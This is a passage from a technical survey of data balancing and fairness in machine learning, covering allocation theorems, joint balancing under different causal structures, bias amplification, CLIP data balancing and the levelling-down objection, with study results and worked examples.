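They prove part of this for networks with fixed embeddings and a retrained final layer. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose that the distance between two groups' embeddings is at most ε among positive examples and among negative ones. For any two final layers, trained on different allocations, the accuracies on group g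 then satisfy

|Acc′_g − Acc″_g| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

where Acc′ and Acc″ are the balanced accuracies of the two models on the whole test set.

The proof uses the fact that a final layer divides the space of embeddings into a positive and a negative region. Its accuracy on a group's positive examples is the fraction of them that fall in the positive region. Since the groups' embeddings differ by at most ε, this fraction is within ε of the fraction for all positive examples. The same holds for negative examples and for the second model. The change in a group's accuracy can therefore differ from the overall change by at most 2ε, with each model contributing at most ε.

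For ε = 0.05 and an overall difference of 0.2 percentage points, a group's accuracy can change by at most 10.2 points. This limit is loose, since the largest change in the X-ray table is 3.4 points. Once ε reaches 0.5, the theorem no longer limits the change. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large effect when the embeddings are far apart, though it allows one.

In a small experiment, a network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and the digits were red or green. The task requires recognising the digit but not its colour. The distance between the embeddings of low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between those of red and green digits, which was close to the distance for a random split. When a group's allocation fell, accuracy dropped sharply for low or high digits but hardly changed for red or green ones, as the hypothesis predicts. None of the three common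 explanations could account for this difference, because all these groups had the same class balance, initial accuracy and share of the original training data.

On X-rays, skin photographs and comments, groups with more distant embeddings were also more sensitive to allocation. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, two cases the theorem does not strictly cover.

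The measured distances only approximate the distance in the theorem. Alloula and colleagues calculated the distance separately for each coordinate of the embeddings and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike in every coordinate and still differ in how the coordinates combine, so the average can be smaller than the true distance. Small samples inflate the estimate. On skin photographs, where the smallest group had only 60 examples, even random splits had a distance above 0.25. The measured distance is therefore better for ranking attributes than for calculating a guaranteed limit.

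One experiment tested whether separation causes sensitivity by adding a penalty during the first stage of training on X-rays that pulled the groups' average embeddings together. The distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average gain from a larger allocation fell from 1.0 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a worse model might respond less to its training data for other reasons. Both distances are too large for the theorem to explain the change.

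The most practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two radiology models each trained on more than a million images. In both models, embeddings differed most by imaging view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference. A hospital with a limited budget could therefore measure how much embeddings differ between groups before deciding which images to collect.

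The method does not identify the best allocation for the hospital. The experiments covered only yes-or-no tasks with two groups at a time, and they varied only how a fixed amount of data was split between those groups. Broad categories may also hide important differences. For example, the balance among the groups within "non-white" might matter even if the balance of white and non-white patients does not.

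### Adding patients from other hospitals

Raising a group's share of the training data often means adding data from another source. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from the same hospital or from one of the others, and compared the change in each racial group's share with the change in the model's accuracy for that group.

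With logistic regression, they found no significant relationship for any group between its share of the training data and the model's accuracy for that group. Adding only patients from the group in question did not reliably help either. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it for patients in the category "Other". Choosing the hospitals with the most similar patients worked no better. Results with decision trees were much the same. The exception was the study's only neural network, a recurrent network called an LSTM, for which a larger share of Black patients was associated with higher accuracy for that group.

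Many of the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. At one hospital, fewer than 2% of the patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven Black patients. A single changed prediction would then change the measured accuracy for that group by around 14 percentage points.

A second set of results is for predicting deaths in a Boston hospital, with elective, emergency and urgent admissions treated as separate sources. The correlation tables appear to mistakenly pair each group's change in share with the next group's accuracy figures. Pairing them correctly gives correlations from about −0.5 for "Other" to 0.8 for Asian patients. The 0.8 correlation comes from nine comparisons in which accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points, so it is weak evidence that a larger share improves accuracy.

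Tan and colleagues propose that the rate of positive predictions matters more than a group's share. They define mean discrepancy as the difference between the proportion of patients in a group whom the model labels positive and the proportion who really are positive. It can never exceed the error rate:

mean discrepancy = |FP − FN| / N ≤ (FP + FN) / N = 1 − accuracy

Here FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives among N patients. For example, with 12 false positives and 4 false negatives among 100 patients, the discrepancy is 8% and the error rate is 16%. When adding a hospital reduced a group's discrepancy, the group's accuracy tended to rise. Some of this relationship follows from the definitions, since removing false positives in the example lowers both numbers. The discrepancy still reflects a real problem, because a hospital with a different rate of positive cases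 can push predictions for a group too high or too low, even if it supplies many patients from that group.

Recalibrating the predicted probabilities on 200 held-out patients did not solve this problem for everyone. With the least helpful added hospital, recalibration turned an average loss of 3.4 points for White patients into a gain of 1.2. For Black patients the loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points, and for patients in the "Other" group it grew from 3.4 to 13.0. A sample of 200 patients probably includes too few from the smaller groups to calibrate predictions for them.

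### Balanced training for deepfake detectors

In *Fair Talking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared balanced and imbalanced training more directly. They assembled 2,964 real videos of people talking and 23,712 fakes from eight generators, with nearly equal numbers in 48 combinations of gender, race and age. They trained four detectors on 4,743 videos, half of them fake, with either a balanced or an imbalanced demographic mix, and tested them on the same balanced set.

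Each cell in the table gives the result for balanced training, then for imbalanced training. The third column is the percentage of fakes caught when the detector flags at most 0.1% of real videos. The fourth is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of eight combinations of gender and race. The last is the equalised odds gap, which is the largest difference in accuracy between any two of these combinations on either real videos or fakes.

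| Detector | Accuracy (%) | Fakes caught (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Equalised-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.4 / 99.1 | 98.5 / 87.9 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 22.2 / 29.2 |
| FTCN | 98.2 / 97.2 | 37.0 / 29.4 | 3.4 / 3.1 | 31.0 / 49.5 |
| TALL | 99.5 / 97.4 | 90.0 / 68.0 | 1.2 / 3.5 | 11.1 / 22.2 |
| Adapter | 99.8 / 96.5 | 97.8 / 79.9 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 5.6 / 5.7 |

Balanced training improved accuracy for all four detectors. It also reduced the equalised-odds gap for all of them, though only barely for Adapter, and clearly reduced the accuracy gap for two. In a second comparison, with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos per training set, every detector had higher accuracy and a smaller accuracy gap with balanced data. The imbalance in that comparison was moderate, with 65% of the people male, 40% White and 11% Black.

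The consistency across detectors and sizes is encouraging, but the individual gaps are very imprecise. The test set has 291 real videos, or about 36 for each combination of gender and race, so one misclassified video changes a group's accuracy on real videos by almost three points. For Xception with balanced training, the 95% interval for the equalised-odds gap runs from 10 to 36 points. The intervals also exclude variation between training runs. The figures for fakes caught are fragile too. Because 0.1% of 291 is less than one video, the threshold depends only on the real video that the detector rates most likely to be fake.

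The gaps can vary considerably between training sets. Xception had an equalised-odds gap of 8.3 points after training on an imbalanced set of 1,489 videos, compared with 22.2 points after training on the balanced set of 4,743. After balanced training, FTCN still caught more fakes of men (43%) than of women (31%) at the strict threshold.

The detectors also may not have learned to detect fakes in general. The real and fake videos mostly show different people, so a detector could tell the two sets apart by features of the faces. When Wu and colleagues tested videos in which each fake showed the same person as a real one, Xception's AUROC fell from 99.98% to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. A balanced mix of people may have helped the detectors partly by changing how well this shortcut worked for each group.

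### Possible reasons for the different results

In the deepfake benchmark, Wu and colleagues drew both training sets from one collection and kept the number of videos and the ratio of real to fake the same. In the intensive-care study, Tan and colleagues changed the hospital along with the racial mix, which also changed the patients' illnesses, how staff kept records and the rate of positive cases. These other changes could have hidden any benefit from a group's larger share. Adding thousands of skin images from SONIC made a model worse, which shows that such effects can be large. The contrast between the two studies is therefore not good evidence that balancing works for faces but not for patients.

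Latent separation may also explain part of the difference. A deepfake detector examines the face, where age, sex and race are visible, whereas the signs of fluid around the lungs may look much the same in men and women. Wu and colleagues did not measure distances between the groups' embeddings, so this explanation is untested for deepfake detectors. They also changed gender, race and age together, so it is impossible to tell which of the three mattered.

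The amount of retraining probably matters too. Alloula and colleagues found that allocation had little effect when they retrained only the final layer, but a much larger effect when they trained the whole network from scratch. Other possible reasons are that some groups are harder to classify than others, that the causal structure of the data prevents balancing from working (see the next section), or that the chosen groups do not match the source of the errors.

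### Balancing within diagnoses

In medical data, changing the demographic mix of patients usually changes the mix of diseases. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, separated the two by balancing demographic groups within clusters of similar diagnoses. They used 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients and trained models for 25 organs to predict a patient's sex, age group or self-reported race. They wanted to find out how much demographic information the slides contain, because a disease-detection model could use it as a shortcut.

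They turned the text of each diagnosis into an embedding and ran k-means on the embeddings for each organ. One of the ten breast clusters contained mainly benign lumps called fibroadenomas, and 30.3% of its patients were aged 20 to 34, compared with 10.2% of all breast patients. Balancing the age groups over the whole pool would leave this link in place, so a model could still predict that a patient with a fibroadenoma was young. Balancing within each cluster, which is a form of joint balancing, removes the link.

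Two of the training methods built small sets with one case from each demographic group, repeating cases from smaller groups where necessary. They differed only in that one took all the cases in a set from the same diagnosis cluster, while the other took them from anywhere in the pool. The table gives the AUROC averaged over organs for these two methods, for ordinary random draws, and for simple balanced draws of single cases.

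| Predicted attribute | Random draws | Balanced draws | Balanced sets, whole pool | Balanced sets, within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.697 |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.670 | 0.653 |
| Race | 0.662 | 0.644 | 0.607 | 0.594 |

The last two columns are the fair comparison for measuring the effect of balancing. Balancing within diagnoses lowered AUROC by 0.005 for sex, 0.017 for age and 0.013 for race, so the mix of diagnoses accounts for only a small part of what the models could detect. The much larger drop between the second and third columns has another cause. Training on sets added up the losses of several cases before each update and used a different number of cases per epoch, so comparing those two columns does not isolate the effect of balancing.

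Testing the first two methods separately within each diagnosis cluster, without retraining, also gave small drops of about 0.01 to 0.02. However, the clusters come from short diagnostic texts and miss differences in severity, medical history and doctors' decisions about whom to biopsy. These differences might explain some of the remaining signal. Skin pigment is another plausible source of the signal for race in skin slides, where the AUROC was still 0.728.

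Simple balancing changed little here, and larger groups were not always easier to identify. White patients had more training cases than Black patients but a lower AUROC, and the youngest and oldest age groups were easier to identify than the more common ones in between. These results are for predicting demographic attributes, so they do not show whether balancing would make a diagnosis more accurate for any group.

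Chen and colleagues show that separation between groups can survive careful balancing. Sex was still detectable in stomach tissue with an AUROC of 0.865 after balancing within diagnoses. If a disease model's embeddings separated men and women as strongly, Alloula and colleagues' theorem could not rule out a large effect of allocation. Chen and colleagues did not test for this effect by training a disease model on different allocations.

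## Why balanced data can still give an unfair model

Training on equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee that a model will treat them equally. One reason is that a sampler can balance the groups without changing the link between group and label. Suppose a bank has records of 800 borrowers from group A, 60% of whom repaid their loans, and 200 from group B, 30% of whom did. The table shows the four combinations of group and label under different ways of drawing 1,000 examples.

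| Sampling | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted | Repayment rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 480 | 320 | 60 | 140 | 60%, 30% |
| Equal groups | 300 | 200 | 150 | 350 | 60%, 30% |
| Joint balancing | 432 | 368 | 108 | 92 | 54%, 54% |
| Four equal cells | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50%, 50% |

Even with equal groups, members of A are still twice as likely to have repaid, so a network can still use group membership to predict repayment. Joint balancing, using the formula given earlier, prevents this by making label and group independent in the sample. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 540 repaid and 800 belong to group A, so it draws 540 × 800 / 1,000 = 432 borrowers from A who repaid. Drawing equal numbers from all four cells also makes label and group independent, but it changes the overall shares of the groups and labels.

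Balancing only the labels can unbalance the groups. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the examples are positive, and one of two groups contains all of the positives and a third of the negatives. That group makes up half of the data before the labels are balanced and two-thirds afterward.

### Four causal structures

Joint balancing changes how often each combination appears, but not what the examples in it look like. To find out when this is enough, Schrouff and colleagues use causal graphs, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. They prove that joint balancing yields an accurate model whose performance does not depend on how strongly label and attribute are correlated, provided that two conditions hold in the original data:

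- Among examples with the same label, the features that carry information about the label do not depend on the attribute.
- Among examples with the same attribute, the other features depend neither on the label nor on the features that carry information about it.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The next table gives results for four structures. The last three columns use test data in which label and attribute are uncorrelated. The equalised-odds gap is the difference in predictions between the two attribute values, averaged over the two labels.

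| Structure | Training data | Accuracy on data like the training set (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely spurious link | Original | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 0.54 |
| | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 0.02 |
| Text causes the label | Classes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
| | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 0.06 |
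| Second, hidden attribute | Jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 0.09 |
| Entangled features | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 0.55 |

When the link is purely spurious, a hidden cause affects both the label and the attribute, and each of these affects a different part of the image. In the experiment for this case, the network had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a strip of red or blue noise covered the top of each image. About 95% of the low digits had red noise and 90% of the high ones had blue. Both conditions hold, and joint balancing worked well. A simple classifier's accuracy at recovering the colour from the network's embeddings fell from 99.6% to 48.6%, about the same as guessing.

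In this example, the text causes the label rather than the reverse. The network had to predict whether readers would rate an Amazon review as helpful, which depends on what the review says. A hidden cause influenced both the rating and an artificial attribute, a meaningless ending attached to common words such as "the". On the same test data, joint balancing slightly improved accuracy and did far better on the worst group. The reported accuracies of 65.8% without joint balancing and 57.4% with it are not directly comparable, because they come from different test data and the higher figure includes the benefit of using the attribute as a shortcut. Joint balancing still falls short of the best possible model, because it distorts the relationship between the text and the attribute.

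For example, take 400 reviews, with 100 for each combination of quality (good or poor) and word ending (X or Y). Suppose readers rate 80 of the good X reviews helpful, 60 of the good Y reviews, 40 of the poor X reviews and 20 of the poor Y reviews. Balancing jointly by ending and rating gives helpful X reviews and unhelpful Y reviews a weight of 0.83, and the others a weight of 1.25. Good reviews then make up 46% of X and 54% of Y, instead of half of each. In removing the link between ending and rating, the sampler has created one between ending and quality.

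The researchers then added a second, hidden attribute to each digit image, a green cross that was on one side for 80% of the low digits and on the other for 90% of the high ones. They balanced the digits and the noise colours but not the crosses, so the network could still use the cross as a shortcut. Its accuracy dropped by 12 points on test data where the cross's position was unrelated to the digit. The training may also have gone poorly, since the cross alone should have been enough for about 85% accuracy on the training data, but the network reached only 76.9%.

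Balanced data can also give an unfair model when features are entangled, meaning that a single feature depends on both the label and the attribute. In one example, the noise was blue if the digit was high, if the attribute was 1, or both. Red noise therefore always meant a low digit, even though the label and attribute were independent. A model given only the colour would predict a high digit with probability 2/3 for blue noise and 0 for red. Its average prediction would be 2/3 when the attribute was 1 and 1/3 when it was 0, so it would violate demographic parity despite the perfectly balanced data.

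In the test data, the colour depended only on the attribute, so some high digits had red noise. These digits are probably the group with zero accuracy. Reweighting the training data could not have prevented this, because it contained no high digits with red noise.

### Adding a fairness penalty

When balancing is not enough, a developer might add a fairness penalty to the loss. Schrouff and colleagues penalised differences between the model's outputs for the two attribute values, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. They compared only examples with the same label for the digit tasks, as equalised odds does, and all examples for the reviews, as demographic parity does.

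The penalty made little difference for the purely spurious link, which balancing had already removed. For entangled features, a medium penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially. Among digits with the same label, shape does not depend on the attribute, so the network could stop using colour and keep using shape. But with the hidden cross, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to chance. The researchers suspect that the penalty pushed the network to rely entirely on the cross.

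On the reviews, balancing and the penalty worked against each other. Before balancing, good reviews were equally common with both endings, so a model could use quality without being penalized. After balancing, the share of good reviews differed between the endings, so the penalty discouraged the model from using quality. In the experiment, the penalty made accuracy almost independent of the shortcut's strength on the original data, but on balanced data a medium penalty made accuracy depend on it more. A developer using this kind of penalty on a task where the input causes the label should therefore leave the data unbalanced.

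### Clues that nobody has labelled

Many features of real images could act like the green cross. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, looked for the influence of such features in COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and imSitu, which has labels for activities such as cooking. They trained one classifier to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from its correct labels, and another to guess it from the scores an image model gave those labels. They call the accuracy of these guesses leakage. Because they tested on equal numbers of men and women, leakage would be 50% if the labels or scores revealed nothing about gender.

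A model that makes random mistakes leaks less than the correct labels do, so they also measured leakage from the correct labels after adding enough random errors to match the image model's F1 score. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the leakage from these altered labels. The F1 score combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right.

| Data | Training images | Leakage from labels (%) | Leakage from model (%) | Amplification (points) | F1 (%) |
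|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |

In the balanced versions, each object or activity appeared with men and women about equally often, so the correct labels contained almost no information about gender. The model's scores still contained such information, and amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features cause this. For example, children may appear in many cooking scenes, and may appear more often with women than with men. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking more often for women, even if the data set has equal numbers of men and women cooking.

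The absolute size of the amplification is less certain, because one classifier guessed gender from the model's detailed scores, while the other had only yes-or-no labels. Scores can reveal more about gender than labels can, even when the model's final decisions are unbiased. Leakage also suggests only that a model may be unfair, and doesn't measure how many more mistakes it makes about women than about men.

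Their remedy was adversarial training. A second network tries to guess gender from the image model's internal features, and the image model learns to do its task while making those guesses fail. It minimises

task loss − λ · (loss of the gender-guessing network)

where λ sets the strength. On the original COCO data, this reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. Applying it to the balanced data brought amplification down to 2.5 points, but F1 was then 39.0%, mostly because balancing had discarded nearly three-quarters of the images.

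### Models that match images and text

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried to balance some of these extra clues as well. They trained more than 150 models to match images with captions, most of them on 1 billion image-caption pairs, and measured two kinds of bias:

- *Representation bias* is a general tendency to prefer one gender. They measured it as the average difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman" on ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which show no people.
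- *Association bias* is a link between gender and something else, here an occupation. They measured how much more strongly a model connected an occupation with images of one gender than with images of the other.

Their balancing method gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1 and keeps the example with that probability. For each attribute s with a target share π, and each label y, it looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

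E[q (s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q (s − π) y] ≈ 0

The first condition gives the attribute its target share, and the two conditions together remove its correlation with the label. The method allows groups to overlap, so it is more flexible than drawing equally from separate cells. In these experiments, the method kept about 90% of the data.

Balancing gender and occupation reduced both kinds of bias. A further test also balanced gender against related items, such as computers and briefcases. Without this step, a model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. The extra balancing reduced representation bias further in some models but made association bias worse than balancing gender and occupation alone. Probably no set of weights could satisfy all the conditions at once, so the sampler met the original ones less well. Balancing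 every related item may therefore weaken the most important correction.

Timing also mattered for representation bias, which depended mainly on the last data the model saw, even if that data made up only 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether early or late. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore make a model look neutral on photographs without people while leaving most of its stereotypes about occupations in place.

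Balancing usually improved image classification but made models worse at retrieving the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Balancing had removed many pictures of people, which are rare in the classification tests but make up more than 40% of COCO, one of the retrieval tests. In a later experiment with filtered data and a newer training method, SigLIP, balancing slightly improved both classification and retrieval. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

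The SigLIP model still had strong stereotypes after its training data was balanced. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it had to choose which one had a certain occupation. On one set of faces, the gap between the two genders for the most biased occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, so the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time, down from 69%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but needs to be combined with other methods.

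### Groups that are harder to learn

Even without shortcuts, equally common categories can differ in difficulty. In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) studied two image collections, each with the same number of examples in every class. In CIFAR-10, a network recognised 89% of cats, compared with an average of 95% over all ten classes. In CIFAR-100, it recognised 95% of motorcycles but only 51% of boys.

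Their method deliberately unbalances such data. It measures the difficulty of each image by its margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, averaged over training. Images with small margins are hard. If H_c is the average difficulty of class c, n_c its original size and N the total number of images, the new size is

n′_c = n_c + α (N · H_c / Σ_k H_k − n_c)

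A class of 500 images that is 20% harder than average grows to 600 when α is 1 and to 700 when α is 2, while easy classes lose their easiest images.

Results depended heavily on which images were added to the hard classes. Duplicating images had little effect, as did SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between similar ones. Adding the hardest images from a large synthetic collection worked better. At best, it reduced the difference in recall between the easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Recall is the share of a class's images that the network identifies correctly. In a separate test on reduced versions of CIFAR-100, adding real images that the researchers had set aside narrowed the gap by about four points. When a network already fits its training images, improving it on the hard classes evidently requires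 new information about them rather than repeated images.

Most of the recall gap remained. With more training images of boys, a network labels more pictures as boys, including pictures of other people, so recall for that class rises but precision, the share of those labels that are correct, falls. Classes with low recall usually had low precision too, so narrowing the recall gap widened the precision gap. Average performance stayed about the same or rose slightly. These experiments concern classes of objects and people, not demographic groups within a class, but the same problem can arise whenever one group's examples are inherently harder. Allocation also matters more for some groups than for others (see the previous section).

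### Two fairness criteria on one data set

A balanced data set can also lead to a model that satisfies one definition of fairness and fails another. If a model satisfies equalised odds, it has the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) in both groups. The difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions is then

(TPR − FPR) · (r_B − r_A)

where r_A and r_B are the true shares of positives in groups A and B. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20%, and true shares of 30% and 20%, the model gives positive predictions to 38% of A and 32% of B. Joint balancing makes the two shares equal in the training data, so both criteria can hold there. They separate again when the model meets people from the original population.

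*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, by Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, compared several ways of balancing census records by race and income, using SMOTE to create extra examples. The model was logistic regression, not a neural network. The gaps below are the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's, so a negative value means fewer positive predictions for the disadvantaged group. The third column averages the gaps in the true-positive and false-positive rates.

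| Training data | Demographic-parity gap | Average odds gap | True-positive gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Joint balancing | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Joint balancing, favouring borderline examples | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Four equal cells | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With four equal cells, the equalised-odds gaps almost vanished, but the demographic-parity gap hardly changed. Joint balancing halved the parity gap, partly because the resulting model separated high and low earners less well, which reduces the gap by the formula above. Its balanced accuracy was 0.68, so its TPR and FPR differed by only 0.36, against 0.52 for four equal cells. Favouring borderline examples brought the parity gap closest to zero and reversed the gap in true-positive rates.

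The pattern was similar across ten data sets. Sampling near the boundary between positive and negative predictions ranked best on demographic parity, while uniform sampling ranked best on equalised odds. Developers therefore have to decide which fairness criterion to use before choosing a sampling method.

### The levelling-down objection

Both criteria compare groups, so a model can meet them by getting worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it identifies 75% of the cases among Black patients and 90% among white patients. Lowering the threshold for Black patients might raise their figure to 82%, but it would also cause more false alarms. If lowering the threshold further would cause too many, the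 developer can still close the gap by reducing the white patients' figure to 82%. More white patients would then go without follow-up care, with no benefit to any Black patient.

Developers may make the better-off group worse off without intending to. Most fairness methods look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally, and accuracy falls least when they change the decisions the model is least confident about. Some of these are in the better-off group. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group would mean changing more confident decisions, which would reduce accuracy more. In examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, including one that reweighted the training data, Mittelstadt and colleagues found that the worse-off group improved while the better-off group got worse. They note that the usual reports give only the size of the gap, not which group gained or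 lost.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme version in large image networks, where many fairness methods lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-off. Their explanation starts by dividing a group's error into noise in the labels, bias (the error that remains because the model cannot fit the data) and variance (the extra error on new examples). A large network fits its training data almost perfectly, and most image collections have only one label per image, so noise and bias nearly disappear. The gap between groups A and B is then approximately

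|V_A − V_B|

where V is a group's variance. A penalty calculated on the training data cannot detect this gap, because the training errors are close to zero in both groups. It may still narrow the gap by making the network worse in general, since a model that guesses at random satisfies equalised odds perfectly.

Schrouff and colleagues' hair-colour experiment on CelebA shows that a model with a smaller fairness gap can be less accurate for its worst-served group. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4% and cut the equalised-odds gap from 0.243 to 0.125. A fairness penalty on the original data cut the gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. Accuracy under the penalty varied widely between runs, but even a much better run would have been far below joint balancing.

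Philosophers have debated the same objection for decades. Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off can still be an improvement in one respect. On this view, abolishing public housing would be good in one respect, because it would remove unequal access to it. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion because they also value welfare, so they can prefer a state in which everyone is better off. Others defend equality for its effects, such as less stigma or conflict. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such effects could in principle justify levelling down, but argue that developers rarely measure them, and that missed cancers are a serious harm to accept for an unmeasured benefit.

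The levelling down they object to is a loss to the better-off group that helps no one else. If balancing lowers accuracy for the majority (see the section on what balanced sampling costs) but improves results for the small group, the question is whether the exchange is worthwhile. Joint balancing on CelebA is an exchange of this kind, whereas the penalty reduced performance on the worst group.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging methods by their accuracy on the worst-off group. They also propose a sampler that helps this group. It uses held-out data to find the group with the lowest accuracy, then adds varied synthetic images of it. Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with minimum rates, for example by requiring the cancer system to find at least 85% of cases in every group. There is then no reason to make results worse for the better-off group. But a minimum for recall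 also needs a limit on false alarms, because a system that flags every patient finds every case in every group.
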